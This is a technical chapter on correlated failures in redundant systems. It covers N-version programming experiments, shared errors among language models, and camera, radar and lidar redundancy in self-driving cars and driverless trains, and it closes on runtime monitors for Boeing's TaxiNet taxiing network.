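Software engineers had already faced this question with N-version programming, which dates from the 1970s. Several teams write the same program without talking to each other, and the system uses the majority answer. Knight and Leveson (1986), in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, tested whether such programs fail independently.

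Students at the University of Virginia and the University of California at Irvine wrote 27 versions of a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor missile. Each version had to pass its own set of 200 random test cases to enter the experiment. The researchers then ran all 27 on a million more cases and compared the answers with those of a reference program that had been through several million tests.

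Six of the programs never failed, and the worst failed on just under 1 percent of the cases. If the programs had failed independently at these rates, two or more would have failed together on about 126 cases. They did so on 1,255, and on two of those, eight programs failed at once. One program from Virginia and one from Irvine failed together 325 times, although independent failures at their separate rates would have produced about two joint failures.

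Some of the student programmers made the same mistake when checking whether three points lie on a straight line. A program can do this by calculating the angle at one of the points, which is either 0 or 180 degrees if they do, but these students forgot the 180-degree case. Knight and Leveson later found that seemingly unrelated faults, in different parts of two programs, could also make both programs fail on the same input.

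The experiment drew strong criticism, mostly from Algirdas Avizienis of UCLA, a leading advocate of N-version programming, and from his former students. They objected that a six-page specification left little room for diversity, that the programmers were students following no prescribed method, and that 200 test cases were too few. They argued that a disciplined process would have removed most of the faults, and said their own experiments had found very few identical faults.

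In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson argued that their critics had never tested whether programs fail independently. The critics' counts of identical faults were not such a test, because different faults can also make programs fail together. The UCLA specification was longer, they said, because it prescribed algorithms, which makes programs more alike. Programs had to pass the 200 test cases to enter the experiment, and the students had already done their own testing by then. The hypothesis of independent failures had also been rejected in a NASA-led experiment with 20 programs, in which one of the critics took part.

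The reply is convincing on the main point, though small student programs can't show how strongly the failures of professional avionics software are correlated. Knight and Leveson limited their conclusion to the problem they had used, and asked for caution wherever a reliability calculation depends on independence.

Redundancy still helped in the same data. Among the 27 programs, a single version failed on 0.07 percent of cases on average, and a vote among three versions failed on 0.004 percent, about 17 times less often. If the programs had failed independently, the vote would have failed on only about 0.0001 percent of cases, so the actual rate was nearly 40 times higher than predicted. In the NASA experiment, voting reduced failures by a factor of 30.

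### Why some inputs defeat everyone

A year before the full results appeared, Eckhardt and Lee (1985) showed in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software* why programs written in complete isolation can still fail together. They considered all the programs that different people might write for the same specification. For each input x, θ(x) is the share of these programs that fail on it. The average of θ over all inputs is p, the failure probability of a program chosen at random.

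Now choose two programs at random. On a particular input x they fail independently, so both fail with probability θ(x)². Averaged over all inputs, the joint failure probability is

average of θ² = p² + variance of θ.

The variance is zero only if every input is equally difficult. If some inputs are harder than others, the two programs fail together more often than they would if their failures were independent, even though neither programmer knew of the other. The variance equals the term ρp(1 − p) in the earlier formula, so differences in difficulty alone can make the channels' failures correlated.

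Suppose one image in 600 is so difficult that 60 percent of all networks get it wrong, and no network fails on any other image. A network then fails on 0.6/600 of the images, or one in a thousand, and two networks fail together on 0.36/600, or 6 × 10⁻⁴. These figures correspond to a correlation of 0.6 between the networks' failures. If the system fails only when every network fails, three networks reduce the failure probability to 3.6 × 10⁻⁴ and five reduce it to 1.3 × 10⁻⁴, whereas three independent networks would reduce it to 10⁻⁹.

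A majority vote does even worse. On each difficult image, at least two of three networks are wrong with a probability of 65 percent, compared with 60 percent for a single network. Adding more voters raises the failure rate further, because most networks are wrong on these images.

The model assumes that both channels come from the same population. If they come from different ones, the covariance of their two difficulty functions replaces the variance. This covariance is small if different inputs are hard for each channel, and it can even be negative. This is the argument for giving channels different physical sensors, since the difficulty functions of two networks that receive the same camera image can differ less.

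Testing can also affect diversity. *The Effect of Testing on Reliability of Fault-Tolerant Software* examines how debugging makes each version more reliable but may also make the versions more alike. If developers test two networks on the same images and correct the errors they find, the remaining errors will mostly be on images missing from the tests, and both networks will share them.

### Shared errors in language models

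Interest in N-version programming has revived because software has become cheaper to write. Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) reports that people have begun to generate many versions of a program with language models, since the cost of writing each one separately was always a major obstacle. Large studies have also measured the errors that language models share. These studies used written questions, so they provide little evidence of how often two pedestrian detectors would fail together, but they cover far more models, many from competing companies, than the image experiments do.

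*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 350 models. On one set of four-option questions, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time, compared with 33 percent if they had picked among the wrong answers at random. On another set, where most questions had ten options, the figures were 42 and 13 percent. Models from the same company or with the same architecture agreed more often. So did more accurate models, even when their companies and architectures differed.

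That last finding is a problem for redundancy, because engineers want to combine their best models. It fits the idea that questions vary in difficulty. As models improve, they probably stop making mistakes on easy questions first, and the questions they still get wrong are hard for all of them.

Voting among such models can make matters worse. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models answered 84.3 percent of the questions correctly, while the best single model managed 90.5 percent. At least one of the 15 was right on 98.4 percent, but a vote has no means of knowing which one. Models that failed on the same question chose the same wrong answer 87 percent of the time. (The best model is a demanding standard, since a vote that includes weaker models might lose to it even without correlated errors.)

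*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini, compared with typical values of 0.1 to 0.3 among people. If the models' errors are about equally large, averaging the three forecasts reduces the variance of the error by only 15 percent, instead of the 67 percent that independent errors would allow. Part of this correlation comes from the unpredictability of the events themselves. Three perfect forecasters would each give heads a 50 percent chance in a coin toss, so they would all have the same error whichever way the coin landed.

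### Voting and comparison

Redundant systems can handle disagreement between channels in two ways. A voting system, usually with three or more channels, uses the majority's answer and keeps operating. The vote masks the error, which may go unnoticed. A comparison system requires two channels to agree, and stops or hands over to a backup if they don't.

Knight and Leveson describe how the Airbus A310 controlled its slats and flaps, the movable surfaces that increase a wing's lift at low speed, with two different programs running on separate processors. The system disconnected itself if the programs' outputs differed by too much for too long, and the crew could still land safely without it. On the railways around Gothenburg, two programs controlled the signals, and a disagreement between them turned the lights red.

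Comparison requires less of the channels than voting, because two wrong answers are dangerous only if they match. One of the UCLA critics argued that the 27-program experiment had overstated the failures, since a vote gives a wrong result only when the errors are similar. Knight and Leveson replied that a system also fails if it gives no answer when it should, and that otherwise a program that always aborted would count as perfectly reliable. The critic is right about systems like trains, which can wait at a red signal, while Knight and Leveson are right about systems like aircraft, which have no safe state to fall back on if they lose their flight controls. Eckhardt and Lee assumed this harder case in their model.

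For neural networks, the digit classifiers of Doran and Reif show what comparison costs and what it gains:

| Pair | Same wrong answer | Disagreement | Share of errors missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two convolutional networks | 0.24% | 0.30% | 44% |
| One convolutional, one fully connected | 0.19% | 1.58% | 11% |
| Two fully connected networks | 1.12% | 0.73% | 61% |

The last column gives the shared wrong answers as a fraction of all cases in which at least one network was wrong. In a system that detects errors by comparing the networks' answers, this is the share of errors that goes undetected. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) uses the same ratio to measure shared failures of language models.

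The mixed pair detects most errors, but mainly because its weaker network makes so many of them. The first column is the one that matters for safety. The pair's better network, a convolutional one, is wrong on 0.42 percent of images when used alone, so comparing its answers with those of the fully connected network cuts undetected errors roughly in half. However, the two networks disagree on 1.58 percent of images, which leaves the system without an answer. At ten images a second, they would disagree every six seconds on average, far too often for a system that stops each time.

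Using one language model to check another has the same weakness. Kim and colleagues found that models acting as judges overestimated the accuracy of models weaker than themselves, because a judge accepts a wrong answer if it would have made the same mistake.

How a system should react to a disagreement also depends on which error is dangerous. The runway sign classifier described earlier required both its networks to agree, which reduced false reports but increased misses. A braking system could instead react if either network detects an obstacle. It would then miss only the obstacles that both networks miss, but it would also brake for a false alarm from either one.

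Diversity still helps with all of these rules. In *Modelling software design diversity*, Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2001) found clear evidence that diverse versions are more reliable than a single version, but no agreement on how much more, and they judged the reliability of any particular system hard to assess. The measured gains range from almost nothing for a majority vote among five letter-reading networks to a factor of 30 for NASA's programs. A factor of 30 would be valuable in a car or an aircraft, but engineers can claim it only after measuring how often their own channels fail together.

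## Cameras, radar and lidar as separate channels in cars and trains

Channels with different sensors might avoid the errors that networks share when they all receive the same camera image. A camera depends on the available light, while radar and lidar send out their own signals, so a pedestrian in dark clothes who is barely visible in a camera image can still return a clear echo. If each sensor performs poorly in different scenes, the channels' failures could be close to independent.

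Mobileye, an Israeli maker of driver-assistance and self-driving systems, has argued since 2017 that cameras, radar and lidar fail independently enough to justify multiplying their failure rates. Different sensors very probably catch many of each other's misses. But the rates claimed for the combination require the sensors to have almost no misses in common, and Mobileye supports that claim with examples of how each sensor fails rather than counts of how often they fail together.

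### Three subsystems and a vote

Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017), in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, put the rate of fatal accidents with human drivers at 10⁻⁶ per hour. They expect society to demand that machines be a thousand times safer, which gives 10⁻⁹ per hour, the same figure used for airliners. Testing this directly would take more than a billion hours, or a year's driving by 3.3 million cars.

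Their paper introduced Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, a set of formal rules for keeping safe distances and giving way. A car that follows the rules should never cause an accident if it perceives its surroundings correctly and nothing in it breaks, so the safety argument depends heavily on the sensors. Two kinds of sensing error are dangerous. The system can miss a dangerous situation, or it can raise a false alarm, which the paper calls a ghost, by taking a harmless situation for a dangerous one. A false alarm may make the car brake hard with another car close behind.

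The proposed design has three subsystems, each based on a different technology and developed separately. If at least two of them judge a situation harmless, the car treats it as harmless. Suppose each subsystem misses a danger with probability p at most. The vote misses it only if two or more subsystems do, and there are three possible pairs. The paper assumes that for each pair

P(both miss) ≤ c × P(one misses) × P(the other misses),

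where c is a factor that equals 1 if the two are independent. The vote then misses with a probability of at most 3cp². The same reasoning applies to false alarms, so the total for both kinds of error is at most 6cp².

With c = 1, a target of 10⁻⁹ allows p = 1.3 × 10⁻⁵ for each subsystem. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues conclude that about 10⁵ hours of recorded driving are enough to test each one, and engineers can replay the recordings after every major change to the sensing software. Testing the subsystems separately would also greatly reduce labelling costs. Gottschalk and colleagues estimated that labelling the images for a direct test would cost at least 1.2 trillion euros, about a third of Germany's annual economic output.

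### How large the factor c can become

The factor can be as large as 1/p, which happens if one subsystem always fails when the other does. The earlier formula for joint failure gives c = 1 + ρ(1 − p)/p, or roughly 1 + ρ/p, where ρ is the correlation between the failures. For p = 10⁻⁵ the results are:

| Correlation | Factor c | Upper limit for the vote, 6cp² | Compared with target |
|---|---|---|---|
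| 0 | 1 | 6 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 0.6 times |
| 0.00001 | 2 | 1.2 × 10⁻⁹ | 1.2 times |
| 0.001 | 101 | 6.1 × 10⁻⁸ | 61 times |
| 0.01 | 1,001 | 6 × 10⁻⁷ | 600 times |
| 0.1 | 10,000 | 6 × 10⁻⁶ | 6,000 times |

The target leaves room for a factor of only 1.7, so "approximate" independence has to be very nearly exact.

The factor c also grows as the subsystems improve. If radar misses 1% of the dangers that the camera misses, c is about 10 when each subsystem fails once in 1,000 cases, but 1,000 when each fails once in 100,000. Engineers therefore can't measure c on an early prototype and assume it holds for the finished product.

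Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues argue for a small c by comparing the sensors' weaknesses. Radar works in bad weather but can be confused by irrelevant metal objects, which don't confuse cameras. Fog, heavy rain and snow affect both cameras and lidar, but the researchers expect different errors: the camera may miss an object, while lidar may report one that isn't there because particles in the air reflect its pulses. In heavy fog, they add, the car would drive slowly because its sensors are impaired, so a false emergency stop would do little harm.

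This makes it plausible that c is much smaller for a camera and a radar than for two cameras, but it doesn't show that c is below 2. A condition that blinds two sensors to a danger in only one hour in ten million would contribute 10⁻⁷ per hour, a hundred times the target. When only the camera is blind, both of the other sensors have to detect a danger, so the vote misses any danger that either of them misses. An article on MacSurfer made the basic objection that it is far from clear that a situation that fools the camera is no more likely than average to fool lidar.

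### Two subsystems and 100 million hours

Mobileye later grouped its sensors into two subsystems, one with cameras and the other with radar and lidar. Mobileye's *True Redundancy* describes two development cars, each of which drives on one subsystem alone. The production car combines both, with the cameras as the main subsystem. Elsewhere Mobileye states that the probability of the combined system missing a critical object is the product of each subsystem's probability of missing it.

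The failure rates come from Weast (2020), in *Sensors, Safety Models and A System-Level Approach*, written at Intel, which then owned Mobileye. He counts only sensing failures that could make the car break the safety rules, so missing an object 50 metres from the road doesn't matter. He allows each subsystem one such failure in 10⁴ hours, multiplies the two figures and obtains 10⁸ hours between failures of the whole car, ten times better than his goal of 10⁷. A hundred test cars could verify the figure for one subsystem in a few months. (Weast calls the result 10,000 times safer than a human driver, but his own figure of 50,000 hours between injury accidents makes it 2,000 times.)

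Multiplying hours by hours gives square hours, so the calculation leaves out how long a failure lasts. If two subsystems fail independently, each λ times per hour, and each failure lasts T hours, joint failures occur about 2λ²T times per hour. This gives 10⁻⁸ per hour for failures lasting half an hour, which is Weast's result, and less than 10⁻¹¹ for failures lasting a second. The shortcut therefore usually overestimates the rate of joint failures, provided the subsystems are independent.

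If one percent of each subsystem's failures have a cause that affects both, however, the car fails once in a million hours, no matter how brief the failures are. Weast himself says this rate may be unacceptable, because a fleet of a million such cars would have an accident every hour.

How independent the subsystems must be depends on the safety target, and Mobileye has since described a less demanding one. *The Mobileye safety methodology for fully autonomous driving* (Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua, 2024) requires the interval between failures to be at least as good as human statistics and the system to eliminate unreasonable risk. If the human standard is one injury accident in 50,000 hours, two subsystems with Weast's failure rates could share up to 20 percent of their failures and still meet it. It is much easier to believe that the overlap stays within 20 percent than within the 0.1 percent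 that his goal of 10⁷ hours allows.

A sensing error causes a collision only if it happens in a critical situation. *MTBF Model for AVs* (2022), which has co-authors from Mobileye, uses recorded traffic on German highways to account for this. It concludes that a million hours between collisions requires a perception error rate below 10⁻⁵. Engineers still have to show that the combined sensors achieve that rate.

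BMW uses similar reasoning. Werling, Faller and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Integrity Framework for Automated Driving*, describe how the company validated a system that drives in motorway traffic jams at up to 60 km/h. In a simplified example, which they warn isn't realistic in its numbers, a camera, lidar and radar vote on whether to brake for a pedestrian. In 1,000 encounters the three sensors miss none, one and two pedestrians. A standard Bayesian estimate, which adds one to each count to allow for limited data, puts their failure probabilities at 1/1002, 2/1002 and 3/1002. If the sensors are independent, the vote then fails with a probability of

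(1 × 2 + 1 × 3 + 2 × 3) / 1002² ≈ 1.1 × 10⁻⁵.

Werling and colleagues say a direct test would need about 100,000 encounters to give the same estimate, so the design reduces the data required by a factor of 100. They assume independence because the sensors work on different principles, but only "in this first analysis", and their framework includes a separate step for analysing dependent performance.

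That step is essential because without it, the data would support only a failure probability below 0.003, by the rule for failure-free tests, even if the vote never failed in the 1,000 encounters. The rest of the improvement, a factor of almost 300, comes from the assumption. If the second sensor's only miss had coincided with one of the third sensor's two misses, the vote would have failed once in 1,000 encounters, although the three individual scores would be the same.

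### Obstacle detection for driverless freight trains

Trains can usually stop safely when their sensors disagree, which makes redundancy easier to use. In *Probabilistic Risk Assessment of an Obstacle Detection System*, Gleirscher, Haxthausen and Peleska (2023) examine a detector for freight trains that run without staff on board at up to 120 km/h. The hazard is that the detector reports a clear track when the track is obstructed. They set the tolerable hazard rate at 10⁻⁷ per hour, the limit for SIL 3, because a freight train collision endangers fewer people than one involving a passenger train.

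All the channels in the assessed design use cameras. Gleirscher and colleagues suggest radar and lidar only as a further improvement, and rely on different software for diversity. The train has three modules, each with two channels that have separate cameras, processors and power supplies. One channel uses conventional image processing and the other a neural network, and the module reports an obstacle if either detects one. The modules differ in their training and image-processing software, and the train brakes unless all three report a clear track. Apart from hardware faults, which hardly affect the result, a dangerous failure therefore requires all six channels to miss the same obstacle.

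Gleirscher and colleagues assume that each channel misses 4 percent of obstacles. Published results led them to expect no better than 2 percent. A module then misses 0.04² = 0.0016 of obstacles. They also assume that an obstacle or a degraded image occurs twice a day, so the hazard rate is

2/24 × 0.0016³ = 3.4 × 10⁻¹⁰ per hour,

almost 300 times below the limit. (For a single module they print 6 × 10⁻⁵ per hour, but their own factors give 1.3 × 10⁻⁴. The final result is correct.)

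The figure of 4 percent is a placeholder until someone tests a real detector. Gleirscher and colleagues propose a way to do this based on the coupon collector's problem, which is to work out how many packets a collector must buy to get every picture in a series. They first use the network's internal mathematics to divide the images it recognises as obstacles into classes. Testers then draw random obstacle images from a database until every known class has appeared, and estimate how many more they must draw to find a further class that the network misses. If those extra draws reveal no such class, they conclude with a chosen confidence that none exists. But the method can only find kinds of obstacle that are in the database.

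The test of independence is less convincing. For each image, a program identifies the pixels essential to each channel's answer. A chi-squared test, a standard check of whether two variables are related, compares the two sets of pixels across many images. If the sets are unrelated, Gleirscher and colleagues conclude that the channels' misses are independent too.

Two channels that rely on different image features can still fail together. One may detect a fallen tree by its outline and the other by the texture of its bark, and both may miss it at dusk. A test that requires the channels to rely on different pixels could also reject good channels, since two channels that correctly detect an obstacle will often both rely on the pixels that show it.

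Counting the obstacles that both channels miss would be simpler. If two independent channels each missed 4 percent of obstacles, about 16 of 10,000 obstacles would be missed by both. If their misses had a correlation of 0.1, the number would be about 54, a difference that is easy to detect.

Such a test would be worth doing, because the published rate depends on six channels failing independently. The next table uses the beta-binomial model from the sign detector, applied to six channels instead of 12 images. Every channel still misses 4 percent of obstacles:

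| Correlation between channels | Hazard rate per hour | Compared with limit |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.4 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 0.003 times |
| 0.01 | 4.4 × 10⁻⁹ | 0.04 times |
| 0.05 | 3.3 × 10⁻⁷ | 3 times |
| 0.1 | 3.5 × 10⁻⁶ | 35 times |
| 0.24 | 6.8 × 10⁻⁵ | 680 times |

The design can tolerate more correlation between channels than Mobileye's vote, about 0.03 in this model, partly because its target is a hundred times less strict. But an average correlation can again hide rare cases that defeat every channel. The limit allows only about one obstacle in 830,000 to escape all six channels, and a train that meets two obstacles a day would take over 1,100 years to meet 830,000.

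Gleirscher and colleagues accept that bad weather can affect all the cameras, but they expect at least one channel in each module to detect that its images are unusable and stop the train. This expectation is reasonable for thick fog but less so for light fog that leaves the rails visible and hides a grey boulder. They also acknowledge that the railway standard EN 50129 accepts redundancy only as protection against random hardware faults, so they propose certifying the detector under ANSI/UL 4600, a US standard for autonomous products that allows for errors from imperfect training.

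### What different sensors still share

Replacing some of the cameras with radar and lidar would remove some common causes. Others would remain, because the sensors sit on the same vehicle and usually feed the same computers:

- Weather that weakens a camera's image often weakens lidar echoes too, and wet snow can cover every sensor on the front of a vehicle.
- A parked van hides a child from the camera and lidar alike, and usually from radar. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues deal with this through driving rules, which let the car assume that a hidden pedestrian won't suddenly step out.
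- Unfamiliar objects can defeat several sensors for different reasons. The camera's network may never have seen an overturned lorry, while the radar software may discard its echo because stationary metal is usually a sign or a bridge.
- Training labels may be common to several networks. Labelling one image takes between 5 and 90 minutes by the estimate of Gottschalk and colleagues, so developers have good reason to label a scene once and use the result for every sensor. Anything the labellers overlook is then missing from all the training sets.
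- Fusion software, which combines the sensors' results, can waste correct detections, much as Uber's software did in Tempe.
- Maps can mislead every channel that relies on them. Mobileye's cameras use a detailed map to work out where objects are in three dimensions. If the radar and lidar subsystem assigns objects to lanes with the same map, an outdated lane marking affects both.
- Timing errors shift objects. At 30 metres per second, a clock error of a tenth of a second puts a car three metres from its true position, and a common clock does so for every sensor.

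Separate development teams and separate computers help with labels, software and clocks. They do nothing about a hidden child.

Measurements of how often real sensors fail together are harder to find than claims about it. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues reason from examples, Weast assumes independence, and Gleirscher and colleagues describe a test but report no results. The nearest measurement so far is the correlation of 0.24 from Gottschalk and colleagues' toy experiment with five views of a digit. Such views are more alike than a camera image and a radar echo, so the correlation between real sensors may be considerably lower, but it would have to be thousands of times lower to support a rate of 10⁻⁹.

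### Missed obstacles and false alarms

The rule that combines the sensors also determines how often the vehicle brakes for nothing. Suppose each channel misses one danger in a thousand and raises a false alarm in one harmless situation in a thousand. The table compares five rules, first for independent channels and then for a correlation of 0.1 in the beta-binomial model:

| The vehicle brakes if | Misses, independent | False alarms, independent | Misses, correlated | False alarms, correlated |
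|---|---|---|---|---|
| either of two detects a danger | 10⁻⁶ | 0.002 | 1.0 × 10⁻⁴ | 0.0019 |
| both of two detect it | 0.002 | 10⁻⁶ | 0.0019 | 1.0 × 10⁻⁴ |
| any of three detects it | 10⁻⁹ | 0.003 | 1.8 × 10⁻⁵ | 0.0027 |
| two of three detect it | 3 × 10⁻⁶ | 3 × 10⁻⁶ | 2.7 × 10⁻⁴ | 2.7 × 10⁻⁴ |
| all three detect it | 0.003 | 10⁻⁹ | 0.0027 | 1.8 × 10⁻⁵ |

Mobileye's claim that the two subsystems' miss probabilities multiply applies only if either subsystem can trigger braking on its own, as in the top row. Their false alarms then add up. If the subsystems' errors are correlated, this rule loses most of its reduction in misses but still produces almost all of the extra false alarms.

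Weast regards false alarms as a matter of comfort, because needless braking causes no crash as long as other drivers keep a safe distance. But he also writes that human drivers often follow too closely to be sure of stopping in time. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues instead count false alarms as safety errors, which is why they chose a majority vote.

The freight train follows the opposite policy, since a false detection by any of its six channels stops it. Gleirscher and colleagues don't estimate how often this would happen, because their model contains only situations with an obstacle or degraded images. If each channel processed ten images a second and independently raised a false alarm in one image in 10,000, the train would stop about every three minutes. False alarms probably come in bursts, so the train would stop less often than this, but a railway could hardly accept even one false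 stop an hour.

Designs that compare unlike sensors have the same difficulty in cars. *The Safety Shell* (2023) discusses a design in which a backup takes over when the main and safety perception systems disagree. The main drawback of this design is that the two systems differ in many insignificant ways, any of which can trigger the backup and stop the vehicle.

A majority vote avoids both extremes, but it needs three channels and a yes-or-no question. In slides for investors, Mobileye explains that three systems may each place the lane in a slightly different position, so there is no majority to follow. It proposes giving the three systems different roles as primary, guardian and fallback. The car uses the primary's answer if the guardian accepts it, and the fallback's otherwise. A wrong result again takes at least two errors. Either the guardian accepts a wrong answer from the primary,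 or the fallback is wrong after the guardian has rejected the primary's answer. The failure probability is therefore still of the order of p² if the errors are independent, but this rule is as sensitive to common causes as the vote.

The number of channels can also vary with direction. Mobileye's *Radar & LiDAR Autonomous Driving Sensors* proposes cameras and radar all around the car but only one lidar, facing forward, because radar costs a tenth as much. The sides would have only two kinds of sensor, with no third to settle a disagreement between them.

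### Cameras alone or several sensors

In 2026 the industry is still divided over whether cars need more than cameras. Tesla began removing radar from its cars in 2021 and relies on cameras for its robotaxis too. Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several American cities, combines cameras, radar and lidar. Mobileye develops a camera subsystem that can drive the car without other sensors, then adds radar and lidar for safety.

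Supporters of the camera-only approach point out that people drive with their eyes, and that roads, signs and brake lights are designed for them. Cameras are also cheap and have high resolution. Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, has argued that extra sensors can reduce safety because the software has to choose between them when they disagree. The table of braking rules supports part of this argument, because a second sensor adds its own false alarms if it can trigger braking and its own misses if it can veto braking.

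Those who favour several sensors answer that a camera's weaknesses are physical. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues, who are committed to cameras as the main sensor, list the difficulty of judging distance from a flat image and the sensitivity to low sun and bad weather. Radar and lidar measure distance directly and emit their own signals. If they catch 90 percent of a camera's dangerous misses, only a tenth remain, whether or not the sensors fail independently.

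The testing argument for using several sensors holds only when the safety target is very strict. A camera-only car has a single channel, so its maker can't multiply the failure rates of separate channels and must test the whole system against the full target. Weast's goal of 10⁷ hours between failures, which is hundreds of times safer than his figure for human drivers, would take 30 million failure-free hours to demonstrate. Matching the human figure would take 150,000 hours, which a modest fleet could drive.

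The most useful number in this dispute would be the share of a camera's dangerous misses that radar and lidar also miss. A company that runs a camera subsystem and a radar-lidar subsystem side by side could measure this share from its own recordings. To show with 95 percent confidence that it is below one percent, the company would need about 300 dangerous camera misses, all caught by the radar-lidar subsystem. If the camera has one such miss every 10,000 hours, collecting 300 would take three million hours of driving, or a year's use of 10,000 private cars.

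## The taxiing aircraft: a learned component behind a monitor

Engineers can let one learned component steer the aircraft and add a simpler function that checks it, instead of adding channels that all do the same job. This runtime monitor only has to detect bad steering early enough for a backup to prevent an accident.

Boeing's TaxiNet, an experimental neural network that guides an aircraft along the centreline of a taxiway, shows how a learned component could work behind a monitor. Its position estimates are often wrong, but other instruments can check them, and a taxiing aircraft can usually stop safely. The monitor must still be very reliable. If a network fails dangerously once in 1,000 hours, the airliner standard allows at most one in a million of those failures to go unhandled.

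### How TaxiNet steers

*Closed-Loop Analysis of Vision-Based Autonomous Systems* (Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues, 2023) describes the system as a loop. A camera photographs the taxiway, and the network estimates the aircraft's distance from the centreline in metres and the angle between its heading and the line. A conventional controller program uses these estimates to steer. The aircraft moves, and the camera takes the next image.

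On 11,108 test images, the network's estimates were off by an average of 1.2 metres and 7.9 degrees. A single error of this size is harmless if the next estimates correct it, so the analysis looks at two unsafe outcomes. The aircraft can leave the taxiway by straying more than 8 metres from the centreline, or it can turn more than 35 degrees away from the line, which makes it difficult to manoeuvre back.

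### Replacing the network with a table of errors

The network and the images are too complex to analyse directly, so Păsăreanu and colleagues replaced the camera and network with a table of error probabilities. They divided the distance from the centreline into five bands and the heading into three. For each true band, they counted how often the network reported each of the possible answers. The results for heading were:

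| True heading | Test images | Reported as straight | Reported as left | Reported as right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straight | 7,035 | 67.5% | 30.4% | 2.1% |
| Left | 2,101 | 4.3% | 95.7% | 0% |
| Right | 1,972 | 37.7% | 10.7% | 51.6% |

The network is much better at recognising a left heading than a right one, possibly because of the camera's position. Its most worrying error is that it reports 10.7 percent of right-heading images as left, since the controller may then turn the aircraft even further to the right.

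The rest of the analysis is a Markov chain, a model in which the probabilities of the next state depend only on the current one. The state s is the aircraft's true position and heading, and α(s, y) is the probability that the network reports y in that state. The probability of moving from s to a new state s′ is

P(s → s′) = sum of α(s, y) over all reports y that make the controller steer the aircraft from s to s′.

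A standard program then calculates the probability of reaching a dangerous state within a given number of steps. The calculation needs to cover only short stretches, because another part of the system sets waypoints along the taxiway and TaxiNet steers only from one to the next.

Păsăreanu and colleagues also tested a monitor, which they call a run-time guard. It uses rules to flag values inside the network that tend to accompany errors of more than 1 metre or 5 degrees. If an image fails the check, the system takes another. After a set number of failures in a row, it hands control to a fail-safe, such as the pilot. About 82 percent of the test images passed.

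The code in the extended version, *Closed-loop Analysis of Vision-based Autonomous Systems* (2023), gives the following probabilities over four steps for an aircraft that starts on the centreline and points straight ahead:

| Outcome within four steps | Without the guard | With the guard |
|---|---|---|
| Leaves the taxiway | 0.9% | 0.4% |
| Turns more than 35 degrees | 1.7% | 0.8% |

The guard roughly halves the danger. The percentages would be unacceptable in service, but the model is coarse and the system was at an early stage. Păsăreanu and colleagues say that their industrial partner cared more about the trends than the exact values, and began retraining the network in response to the error tables.

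They also calculated confidence intervals for these probabilities. Like the generalisation bounds, the intervals hold only if the test images are independent and resemble those captured in service.

### Where the analysis assumes independence

The Markov chain is more realistic than the binomial formula for the sign detector, since an error can change the probability of the next one by moving the aircraft. But once the aircraft's state is known, the earlier errors have no further influence. If the aircraft passes through states s₁, s₂ and s₃, the probability that the network reports y₁, y₂ and y₃ there is

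α(s₁, y₁) × α(s₂, y₂) × α(s₃, y₃).

This amounts to choosing a new test image at random for each step, so an image of a dark evening might come a moment after one of a sunny morning. On a real taxiway, as on the approach to a sign, the light hardly changes between images, so errors tend to persist.

The model also treats the guard's repeated readings as independent. If each image independently has a 17.9 percent chance of failing the check, three in a row fail with a probability of 0.179³, or about 0.6 percent. In steady bad light, the second and third images are likely to fail if the first does, so the system would hand over to the pilot more often than the model predicts. These extra handovers are inconvenient but fairly safe. A series of misleading images that all pass the check would be more dangerous.

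Watson, Alur and colleagues (2025), in *Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception*, measured the effect of lighting by dividing the TaxiNet images into bright and dark ones. The network put the heading in the right band on 91 percent of bright images and only 54 percent of dark ones. They then calculated the probability that the aircraft strays too far from the centreline within 40 steps:

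| Lighting | Probability of straying too far |
|---|---|
| Bright throughout | 3.0% |
| Bright for 20 steps, then dark | 32.3% |
| Dark for 20 steps, then bright | 36.8% |
| Dark throughout | 55.1% |
| Drawn afresh at each step | 30.7% |

(These are worst-case figures for an aircraft that has at least a 90 percent chance of starting on the centreline and pointing straight ahead.)

The last row corresponds to the assumption in the earlier analysis. Its figure is ten times too high for a bright day and far too low for a dark one, but it is nearly right as an average over all runs. The network's overall accuracy implies that about 57 percent of the images were dark. If that share of runs took place entirely in the dark, the average would be about 33 percent. Persistent lighting matters less here than it did for the sign detector, probably because a few errors are enough to push the aircraft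 off course, while the sign detector fails only after seven misses.

Splitting the data by lighting removes one source of correlation. Within each kind of lighting, the analysis still draws every image independently, so it would treat errors caused by glare on wet concrete or worn paint at one airport as independent from one step to the next. *Towards Unified Probabilistic Verification and Validation of Vision-Based Autonomy* (2025) also resamples the environmental conditions at each time step.

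Searching for bad conditions avoids the assumption. In *Formal Analysis and Redesign of a Neural Network-Based Aircraft Taxiing System*, Fremont, Chiu and colleagues (2020) ran a Boeing taxiing network in a flight simulator and searched automatically for conditions that made it fail. They found some in which the aircraft deviated far from the centreline or left the runway. Such a search can uncover errors that last a whole run, but it doesn't show how often the conditions occur in service.

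### The Simplex design

The TaxiNet guard examines the network's own internal values. A more common design, called Simplex, checks what the aircraft is doing. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021) describes its main parts:

- a complex controller, here the learned component, which steers in normal operation;
- a monitor, which watches for an imminent breach of the safety limits;
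- a backup controller, which is simple enough for engineers to verify;
- a switch, which transfers control to the backup when the monitor detects danger.

The learned component may still contain errors that nobody has found. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) explains that the aim is to limit the component's authority, so that it is in control only while the safety conditions hold.

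The switching rule has to allow for the time and distance the backup needs. Suppose an aircraft taxis at 8 metres per second, the system takes half a second to react, and the brakes slow the aircraft by 2 metres per second squared. It then needs

8 × 0.5 + 8² / (2 × 2) = 20 metres

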